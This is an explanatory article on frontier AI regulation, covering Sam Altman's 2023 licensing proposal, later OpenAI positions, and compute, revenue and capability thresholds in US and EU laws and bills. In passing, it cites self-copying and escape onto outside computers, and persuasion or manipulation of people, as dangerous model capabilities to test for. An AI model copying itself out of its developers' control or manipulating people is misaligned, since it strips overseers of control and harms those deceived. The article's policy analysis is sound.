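# Regulating only the most capable AI models to spare startups and open source

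## What did Altman propose, and whom would it have spared?

Frontier AI regulation refers to laws and proposals that put special duties on the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models and leave everyone else under lighter rules. The duties range from publishing safety tests to holding a government licence. Supporters want protection against severe harms, such as help with making a biological weapon, without requiring the same paperwork from startups, university researchers and volunteers. Any such law must define which developers the special duties apply to. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, proposed a version of this to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Other people also proposed schemes that year, so a later law that resembles Altman's proposal may not be based on it.

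An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting the numbers as they go. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP here always means a total, not a rate per second. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Altman and the senators mostly said "open source", a looser term. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time.

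A law can cover models trained with more than a set amount of compute (a compute threshold) or models that can do certain things (a capability threshold). Licensing, the most demanding requirement anyone discussed at the hearing, requires a developer to get official permission before building or releasing a model, and officials can withdraw that permission.

### The proposal

Altman testified beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Companies would test such models before release, bring in outside testers, and publish the results. This wording left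 open the choice between a licence, which officials can refuse, and a register, which only records who is building what. In his spoken opening remarks, Altman left out registration and mentioned a combination of licensing and testing, according to the rush transcript by Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*.

Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman whether an agency should issue licences and be able to revoke them, comparing AI to a nuclear power plant, which nobody may build without permission. Altman agreed to both, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Marcus also wanted licences and an agency. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and told Graham she did not think a new agency was necessary.

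The fullest version came when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman gave three:

- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", enforce safety standards and revoke licences.
- The standards would centre on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model must pass before release. His example was whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
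- Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

This leaves open who would need a licence. Senator Jon Ossoff pointed out that any law must define what it covers, and invited Altman to attempt a definition.

Altman wanted to leave alone smaller companies, open-source models and researchers working at a smaller scale. He said the easiest way to draw the line, though he was not sure it was the best, would be to require a licence from developers who use more than a set amount of compute. That amount would have to change over time, and might need to come down as researchers discover more efficient algorithms, because developers could then reach the same ability with less compute. He preferred a capability threshold, which he called harder to do but more accurate. Lawmakers would list specific capabilities, and a model that had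 them would need a licence. Less capable models would proceed under "a different framework", which he did not describe.

Ossoff asked Altman which capabilities he meant. Altman would have preferred to send a considered answer later, but Ossoff told him to just give his opinion. Altman named the ability to persuade or manipulate a person, influencing their behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

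Helping to create a new pathogen is a narrow skill that a regulator could at least try to test for, but persuasion is a matter of degree, and models already had some ability to persuade. Earlier in the hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript, Altman had told Senator Josh Hawley that the ability of these models to manipulate and persuade was one of his areas of greatest concern, with an election due the following year. Read loosely, a persuasion threshold would have caught GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and probably a number of smaller models too. Altman proposed these thresholds off the cuff, and it would be unfair to treat his answer as a draft statute, but it shows how much the exemption depends on how the capability is worded.

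Altman's preferred threshold, based on capability, was also hard to reconcile with his call for licences for development as well as release, because nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but a capability threshold requires somebody to predict the result of training. Otherwise, the licence in effect governs only release. A small developer may also have to run at least some of the tests the threshold was supposed to spare it, in order to show that its model falls below the threshold.

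### The limits of the exemption

Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cope with such a vast technology. Altman answered that licensing was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at that time. He acknowledged that getting there might take a long time. If Altman is taken at his word, his proposal would have required no licence from anyone in May 2023, including OpenAI, and the protection he promised startups and open source concerned a future regime.

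Altman still wanted startups and open-source projects to follow some rules. When Senator Peter Welch asked what dangers a new agency might bring, Altman said that America might slow its own industry and let China or somebody else move faster, and that regulation might impose a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle and a smaller one could not. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. But in the same answer he said of startups and open-source projects that "we still need them to comply with things", and that a smaller model can still cause great harm. The committee's record does not list what they would have to comply with.

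Altman's answers to Ossoff and Welch also drew different lines. To Ossoff, he described requiring a licence for any model with certain capabilities, whoever built it, but with Welch he distinguished the leading companies from the rest. The two approaches cover the same models as long as only rich companies can build the most capable ones, which Altman expected to remain the case. He told Senator Cory Booker that few companies would have the resources to train true frontier models, and that having fewer companies to watch had benefits as well as dangers. But if a startup built a model above the capability threshold, it would need a licence under the first approach and might not under the second. A large company's less capable model would be exempt under the first but might be regulated under the second. Open-weight projects are the hardest to place, because Altman grouped them with small-scale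 work even though models with published weights can be large.

Marcus, who favoured licensing, said he agreed with everything in Altman's reply to Welch, and added the danger of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. He warned that rules might look like action while achieving nothing, and that "we just keep out the little players" because only the big ones can carry the burden. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, made a similar point about rules that let big companies get bigger. The proposal faced this objection for years after the hearing.

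Marcus also proposed a different threshold. He wanted a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, before a company introduces a product to something like 100 million people. Because this threshold depends on the number of people a product reaches, a small deployment would escape review even if it used a powerful model. Marcus did not apply the threshold strictly, however. He told Hirono that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a model use the internet and work with source code. Somebody outside OpenAI had built it within weeks of OpenAI's release of plugins for ChatGPT. Marcus wanted an outside agency to check such a product for security risks before release, whereas Altman's scheme would have placed this sort of small project under the lighter, unspecified framework.

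### The answers in writing

Senators could send further questions after the hearing, which gave Altman a chance to fill these gaps. In *Questions for the Record*, dated 22 June, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most highly capable foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products). He compared this to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Licence holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security. He listed as open questions how to define such models precisely and how to keep unnecessary regulation from unduly burdening smaller firms. Ossoff had raised the first question and Welch the second five weeks earlier. Altman gave no compute figure or list of capabilities. The printed record contains his replies to four senators,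 but none to Ossoff.

Kennedy had also asked which specific tests a model must pass before release, and Altman described OpenAI's own practice. A safety board gave extra review to models likely to have much greater and more novel capabilities than the company's earlier ones, often because of "significantly superior compute resources or technical parameters" in training. Models technically comparable to those already in use skipped the board, and small tweaks to existing models went through only a subset of the tests. OpenAI thus used compute as an early signal of capability, and it compared new models with earlier ones rather than with a fixed number. To decide whether a model passed, OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as the share of requests in a risky category that the model must refuse. At other times, staff made a broader judgement about whether they understood the risks well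 enough.

On 22 May 2023, between the hearing and those answers, Altman published *Governance of superintelligence* with his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would cover any effort above a threshold of capability "or resources like compute", and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies might adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow.

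Under the heading "What's not in scope", the three wrote that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation, and they gave licences and audits as examples of its burdens. This was the clearest statement of the exemption that year, and it went a little further than Altman's testimony. At the hearing, when Blumenthal asked about testing labs and "nutrition labels" for AI, Altman had welcomed independent audits without limiting them to future systems. The post would exempt developers below the threshold from compulsory audits. Its threshold also seems higher, because the post concerns superintelligence, defined as systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. The proposed authority would deal with existential risk and leave other issues to individual countries. The post does not repeat Altman's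 remark to Welch that small models can do great harm. The three conceded that existing systems carried risks, but judged them comparable to those of other internet technologies and thought society's likely approaches were adequate.

### The position after 2023

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of very large models, arguing that the federal government should set such rules.

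Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, noted how little Altman said about AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023. Altman asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He also called one kind of rule "disastrous", though reporters and commentators have described that rule differently. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described it as a requirement that developers vet their systems before rolling them out. The commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, described it as government approval before a model's release.

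On either description, the 2023 plan included what Altman now rejected: tests before release and an agency that could withhold permission. He could have reconciled the two positions by saying that requiring approval for every model would be disastrous but requiring it for a few would not. But he had dropped the licensing proposal, and his support for softer measures had weakened too. In his 2023 testimony he had praised the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency for technical standards. In 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses whether the industry needed the institute's help with standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), the other three said yes, but Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

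That November, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which considered two scenarios. If AI develops like earlier technologies, OpenAI argued, most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of existing systems should face minimal extra burdens, and certainly no "50-state patchwork". If superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, OpenAI did not expect typical regulation to do much, and it proposed working closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries. It did not propose the licence again.

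By September 2026 the tone had changed again, as OpenAI prepared to release Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Altman called the Trump administration's voluntary review of the model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A week later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wanted common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The duties would fall on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and would exempt startups, small developers and researchers working "nowhere near the frontier".

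OpenAI still wants to spare largely the same group as in Altman's answer to Ossoff, and it still prefers capability as the measure, but it has changed the controls it proposes. Altman asked for a licence in 2023 and opposed pre-release requirements in 2025, while Lehane asked for compulsory testing and outside assessment without a licence. On state law, the company went from complaining of a patchwork to backing frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as a route to a national standard. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the 2025 complaint concerned ordinary developers and existing systems, while the laws concern the leading laboratories. However, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of four further California bills and had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities.

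The proposal is least settled on open-weight models. Lehane did not want frontier safety rules to become "open-weights policy by another name", and argued that most open models compete on cost and control, away from the frontier. He also expected models from around the world, including open ones, to keep getting closer to the frontier of the day. A rule based purely on capability would eventually cover such a model, whoever released it. OpenAI has not said where the threshold would be, and these statements, from the 2023 testimony to Lehane's post, give no compute figure or test score for it.

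## How do laws decide which developers are covered?

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a compute threshold, which Altman called the easiest option, over the capability threshold he preferred. Several of the main laws and bills since 2023 also include a second test based on money.

### Estimating training compute

Developers estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it will train on. Developers break text into tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. For most language models, a good estimate is:

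Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To process a token, the model uses two operations per parameter, multiplying it by an input and adding the result to a running total. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula ignores some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

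Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The computation used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is above a threshold of 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and below one of 10^26. Meta would have needed to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to pass 10^26. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

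Training compute is harder to add up when training has several stages. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, counts the compute used for the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. It does not mention failed runs, or the compute a developer uses to generate training data with another model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that ambiguities in the accounting create loopholes. They want standards that are hard to game without discouraging work that makes models safer.

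### Six compute thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed it at the time. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the order contained two complementary definitions of the models it was concerned with. One described dangerous capabilities, and the other set compute thresholds for who had to report until the Commerce Department wrote its own.

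California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, partly because he objected to a test based on a model's size. Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. New York then amended its RAISE Act to match California more closely. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026), and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's Act.

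| Measure | Compute threshold | Second test | Main duties | Open weights and fine-tuning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | No exemption for open weights | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
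| SB 1047 (California, as passed in 2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, means of shutdown, yearly audit, incident reports; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | No exemption for open weights; separate threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25, which the developer can contest | None | Test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Open-source exemption stops at the strictest tier; large modifications create a new provider | In force; duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
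| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26, including later training | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Published safety framework, report at release, incident reports within 15 days | No exemption for open weights; later training counts | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended in 2026) | Same as California | Same as California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a filing with a state office | Same as California, with an exemption for academic research at the state's universities | Takes effect in January 2027 |
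| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Same as California | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Similar to California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU threshold differs from the American ones in that it treats compute as evidence of capability, which officials can override in either direction. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for the strictest tier. Maldonado explains that a developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the tier because of its capabilities, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes.

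Developers of general-purpose models below that tier still have lighter duties in the EU. They must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duty, but not from the other two. To qualify, they must publish the weights and use a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers who charge for the model or restrict it to research do not qualify. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too much for the exemption whatever its licence, while the 70-billion-parameter model in the example could qualify.

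The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a startup that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a provider itself, with a provider's duties, if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter version.

Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have become responsible for the result. If the fine-tuning fell short of either threshold, the original developer would still have had duties concerning the modified copy. This is awkward for a developer that has published the model's weights, because it cannot take them back.

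The three state laws have no separate threshold for fine-tuning, so whether they cover a company that fine-tunes an existing model depends on how they define a developer. Suppose a startup lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The modified model exceeds 10^26 FLOP if the original training run counts. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, which seems to exclude a startup that used only a little itself. The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lacks those words and covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". An Illinois court might well reach the same result, but the startup would have a weaker argument from the text.

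The state laws do not exempt developers that publish their models' weights. They define deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, so a developer that posts a frontier model for download has deployed it. The developer must describe in its safety framework how it protects unreleased weights, but it may still release them.

### What a second test adds

If compute is the only test, a startup and Google have the same duties once both cross the threshold. SB 1047 added a second test, that training cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. This would have made little difference at first, because training at the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations was already expensive. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip in 2024, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours.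 That costs about $140 million at $2 an hour, but only about $70 million at $1. As computing gets cheaper, a cost test exempts more models above the same compute threshold, even though they are no less capable.

New York's original RAISE Act also had a $100 million compute-cost test and covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Maldonado notes that the March 2026 amendments removed both provisions in favour of California's wording.

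A revenue threshold measures the company instead of the model. Under all three state laws, a "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding the duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. Using the previous year's revenue gives a fast-growing company some extra time before the duties apply. California's sponsors raised the figure from an initial $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

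Smaller companies above the compute threshold still have some duties. For example, a startup with $50 million in revenue might use its investors' money to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that can help design a pathogen. California would require the startup to publish the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and to report any critical safety incident. The startup could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not need a safety framework or have to publish any assessment of whether the model could help with a weapon.

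Frontier developers that don't count as large also face lighter enforcement. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the RAISE amendments, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for large frontier developers. The Illinois text is similar. The California Legislature recognised this gap in its findings for SB 53. It wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation, but it decided not to burden those companies yet.

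### Who can move the thresholds?

Altman had expected any compute threshold to need revising. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Executive Order 14110 gave that power to the Secretary of Commerce. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute figures from 2027, but the $100 million cost test would have stayed in the statute.

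In the three states with laws, only the legislature can change the thresholds. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the sponsors removed this power, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. California instead requires a yearly reassessment. Starting in 2028, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will produce annual reports recommending changes, and the Illinois text requires the state's emergency management agency to produce similar reports starting in 2029.

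A law with a fixed compute threshold will cover more and more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue threshold will exempt many of their developers from the full duties, but it does not extend the law to dangerous models below 10^26 FLOP. The Institute for Law & AI expects thresholds to err by default, possibly both by covering large models that prove harmless and by missing smaller ones that prove harmful. It warned that lawmakers would probably not include a way to update the thresholds unless somebody championed the idea.

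### Reports instead of licences

None of the six measures requires the licence that Altman described. Under the state laws, a large developer writes its own safety framework, sets its own thresholds for dangerous capability and decides for itself whether to release the model. It must publish the framework and follow it, and the state can fine it for failing to, but no official approves the model before release. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It defends their approach as the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The drawback is that a developer can comply fully even if its framework is weak.

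SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the Attorney General could have sued afterwards. The EU AI Act requires developers to test their models and reduce the risks they find. Developers do not need the European Commission's approval to begin selling a model, but the Commission can fine them and order a model off the market.

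The New York and Illinois laws are closer to registration, which Altman's written testimony offered as an alternative to licensing. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file, and it must pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It does not describe what the model can do, and a developer can file it in either state without passing a safety test.

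Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including by following the company's own framework, and describes the company's internal controls. Altman had also wanted independent audits, but his would have checked the model itself against safety standards.

### The two federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft to gather comments before formal introduction, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as the states, but a company must also have more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI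 Goes Federal*. Smaller companies would not have to file even the basic reports. Large developers would need an audit every six months from a government-licensed organisation, though their models would not need a licence. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development.

The same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It supplies the bill text for one part of the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The latest action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is the bill's referral that day to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) misprints the compute threshold as "10✖26", or 260 operations. The sponsors' summary gives the intended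 figure, 10^26.

This bill has three tiers, and the lowest has no revenue threshold. Any company that crosses 10^26 FLOP would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents. The two higher tiers depend on revenue and on AI development spending over the previous three years:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. It must publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit.
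- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether it is controlling catastrophic risk adequately.

The spending test identifies companies that are building expensive models before they have many customers. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending would avoid the full duties in California but count as large under the FRONTIER Act. One with no revenue would still avoid the higher tiers, however much it spent. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the spending test would keep the bill focused on a handful of companies and away from startups. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had similarly argued for regulating the large companies behind the most powerful models, because thresholds based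 on a model's features quickly become outdated.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review all these thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. The bill requires this official to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, taking improvements in algorithms into account. But if better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only Congress could extend coverage to that developer. States could do little to fill this gap, because the bill would override their rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the override is aimed at.

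The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which resembles withdrawing a licence. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only if the Secretary made a new finding. This power would apply to frontier developers in every tier, including a startup too small to need a safety framework.

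## Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

A compute threshold rests on the assumption that models trained with more operations are more likely to be dangerous. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, wrote the fullest defence of the idea, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They concede that compute is a poor measure of risk but argue that it is still the best way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

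### Compute as a first filter

Three correlations connect compute with danger. When developers train a model with more compute, its loss (its error in predicting data, such as the next word of a text) falls along fairly regular curves known as scaling laws. Models with lower loss usually do better at useful tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on them. These correlations are imperfect, because some abilities seem to appear suddenly and the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can cope. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

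A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, so a regulator can require protection against theft while the model is still in training. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. A developer can manipulate a benchmark score without making its model less capable, but cutting compute while using the same methods produces a worse model. Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, using a chip rental price they call optimistic. A high threshold therefore leaves out most startups and universities without a separate exemption.

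Because compute is such a crude measure, they want it to trigger only duties that cost little or can be lifted later. A developer above the threshold would notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. It might also have to take precautions such as stronger security, but could drop them if the model turned out to be harmless. The model's final safeguards would depend on the test results rather than on compute. The US Environmental Protection Agency already works this way, carrying out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar case for registration, because a wrong threshold would mean that some companies do more paperwork than intended.

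Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add a third kind of threshold, set at the amount of harm society will accept. They give each kind a different job:

| Threshold | Example | Main strength | Main weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^26 FLOP in training | Easy to measure, and known in advance | Only loosely related to harm | Choose which models to examine |
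| Capability | The model can give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Closer to harm | Hard to test | Decide when a model needs more safeguards |
| Risk | The model adds no more than a set amount to the chance of such an attack | Concerns the harm itself | Estimates are unreliable | Help to set capability thresholds |

Other industries use risk thresholds directly. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that precisely. Koessler and colleagues would instead start from an acceptable level of risk, trace the ways a model could cause harm, and identify the abilities that would push the risk too high, which become the capability thresholds. The state laws leave this second stage to the developers.

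### Hooker's and Newsom's objections

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks compute is too weak a measure even for the first stage. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she points out that lawmakers never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Justifying a threshold would require knowing which dangerous abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict loss well enough, but they predict particular abilities much less reliably, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models.

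Hooker also gives examples of small models beating large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score for a model of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These examples are slightly weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they compare parameters rather than compute. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Meta trained its model on far more text for its size, so the gap in compute is only about fivefold. The usual formula gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B, against an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Both models are also well below any general threshold in law. Still, Llama 3 8B was clearly better, and a regulator looking only at compute would have ranked it below Falcon.

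Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a threshold, which is to act as a first filter. A first filter doesn't have to rank models correctly, provided that somebody examines the ones it catches. This is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, since testing can clear them, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below it, which nobody examines. The defence therefore depends on such models being rare now and staying rare.

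In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards to even basic uses of large models. These two objections call for different remedies. Rules on particular uses can deal with biased hiring software, and Heim and Koessler agree that compute should play no part in those rules. Such rules help less with a downloadable model that a terrorist uses in private.

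Newsom named no dangerous small model, but there is some evidence that specialisation can make up for size. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compares two models on a standard test of finding the object in an image that matches a phrase. The specialist, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100, while a broader model with 3 billion scored 73.4. This doesn't show that the small model could cause a catastrophe.

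Biology is the more worrying case. Heim and Koessler say that specialised biological tools, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. They are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Hooker notes that one model soon exceeded it sixfold without seeming much riskier than its predecessors, and that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the total. The state laws have only the general threshold, so they would not cover a dangerous biological tool trained with a hundredth of that compute.

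### How capable models fall below the threshold

General models below a threshold can also have abilities that used to require far more compute, mainly because developers keep finding better algorithms and better data. For example, a developer who removes duplicate and low-quality text can get the same result from a shorter training run.

Estimates of the speed of this progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It then used three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability came from compute alone, since Meta had used the same methods at several sizes within each family. It attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but the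 plausible range runs from no fall to a 50-fold one. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of family, with Llama 2 implying a fourfold yearly fall and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold one.

Other recent estimates do little to narrow the range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that compute needs fall severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has used so far to reach each score. Its headline figure depends on subjective weights for the different scores, and the median of the same data is a 16-fold fall. Barnett (2026) reviews the literature in *The Closing Window* and gives a range from threefold to 60-fold.

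Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to match it falls sixfold a year, another developer could do so with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The compute needed would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months. At 60-fold a year this would take about seven months, and at threefold just over two years, which still leaves legislators little time to react.

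These savings may not be equally available to everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes: a new model design, the transformer, and a better balance between parameters and data. The benefit of both depends on the scale of the training run, so an average taken from frontier models may overstate how fast a small laboratory can catch up.

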